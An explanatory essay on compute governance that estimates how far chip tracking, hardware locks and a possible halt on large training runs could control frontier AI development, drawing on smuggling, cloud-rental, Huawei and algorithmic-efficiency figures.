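Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the gap at four months in June, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months for cyber skills in October. So if a government shut down only one company's leading model, anyone with a few servers could probably run something comparable within about half a year. Halting all large training runs would do more, because it would also stop the next open-weight models, though people could keep adapting the existing ones.

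A scheme that acts after publication can limit how many copies run in monitored data centres, but it can't get rid of the model.

### Smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips

Smuggling despite American export controls gives some idea of how many chips might escape these schemes. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. That is about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's, and twice what Plan A would leave untracked. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000.

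Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Plan A might do better than export controls because auditors would follow chips from the factory and China would have agreed to the system. Under export controls, Chinese authorities had little reason to catch buyers of smuggled chips. If China cooperated, a smuggled chip in a known Chinese data centre would also count as covered. But anyone who wanted a secret cluster under Plan A would have a stronger motive than today's smugglers, and perhaps a government's help.

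Rented chips are a different problem because the key holder may not know who is using them, even though they sit in known buildings where a switch can reach them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that cloud companies do not publish how much AI compute Chinese customers rent. The US rule of November 2026 should reveal more about this. Without this information, a rival government planning a shutdown might switch off a country's own sites but leave its rented capacity running.

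#### Huawei's chips

A lock that the United States required in Nvidia chips would not affect chips that Huawei designs and makes in China. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

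Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, gives the best public view of Huawei's large sites. It estimates that the company's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of computing equipment, rising to 141,000 H100-equivalents and 351 MW in early 2028. The site has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. On the assumptions used above, it would need almost a year to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations.

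That is slow, but Huawei's total output still matters for coverage. Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 3% of the total in Voronoi's ranking. A scheme that left out Huawei would therefore miss more than 1.5% of new chips, even if no one smuggled or hid any. High coverage requires China's consent, whatever the United States does with Nvidia.

Estimates for China may also be too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China publishes so little. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese developers prefer to train on Western chips, mostly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable. They can use domestic chips at a higher cost when they have to.

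### Better algorithms shrink the target

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. The EA Crux Project's reference site *Compute & Hardware* cites an Epoch AI estimate that training efficiency doubles about every eight months. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁷ operations to train would take an eighth as many after two years. About 100,000 chips could then train it in 36 days, instead of the 810,000 needed to do so before.

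Trained models are getting cheaper to run as well. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of that drop comes from cheaper hardware, so the number of chips needed has presumably fallen more slowly. But if the number of chips fell 9-fold in a year, two chips could then deliver performance that takes 16 today. A treaty that exempts clusters of 16 chips would have to keep lowering its limit, and inspectors would eventually have to look for single servers.

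A shutdown might slow this progress, because researchers often need big experiments to find out whether an idea works. Nobody knows how large the effect would be, but it would depend partly on whether the agreement made companies publish their methods, as Plan A would, or banned the research.

### The case for partial coverage

Supporters of controls on AI chips reply that few industries are easier to supervise. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, that three companies make most of the special memory they need, and that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that even a technologically advanced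 country would probably need more than a decade to copy this supply chain.

The supplement also argues that large sites are hard to hide. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, gives off a distinctive pattern of heat and usually needs large overhead power lines. Putting it inside a mountain would hide the building but not the delivery of supplies, since even 10,000 chips running on diesel generators would need at least a tanker lorry of fuel every day.

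Horinger supports this argument. Epoch AI has no inspectors there, but it could tell from satellite images when workers cleared the land, when cooling fans started turning and when staff were parking outside a finished building. It also used company disclosures and a local government announcement, which a secret project would not provide. An intelligence agency would have better images and other sources, so a site of that size would probably not stay secret for long, though a hundred smaller sites would be much harder to find.

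The other argument for partial coverage is that it can delay secret training projects. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of discovering such a project. If the project needs six months, they have a 47% chance of finding it before it finishes. If poor connections between sites stretch the work to a year, the chance rises to 72%. Governments could also use the extra months to repair vulnerable computer systems or test defences.

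Growth in chip sales can also help, provided that new chips have locks. If every chip sold from January 2027 needed a licence and sales kept growing at their recent rate, licensed chips would make up 60% of the stock after one year and 84% after two, even though the world will replace its older chips slowly. No such lock is ready, and the 54 million older H100-equivalents would remain. But most of these are in large data centres owned by known companies, where inspectors and power switches could cover them in the meantime.

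These arguments are much stronger for training than for running a finished model. A large training run uses a lot of equipment for weeks or months, so key holders have time to find it, and even an incomplete scheme has a fair chance of stopping it. If a capable model already has copies elsewhere, the same scheme could only reduce how many are running.

According to the supplement, control gets harder every month as chips spread and algorithms improve. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* says the plan assumes it would be about ten years before someone could assemble enough compute without being tracked. Governments could start registering chips now, before they agree on who should hold the keys, because sales records and serial numbers are easiest to collect while the chips are new.
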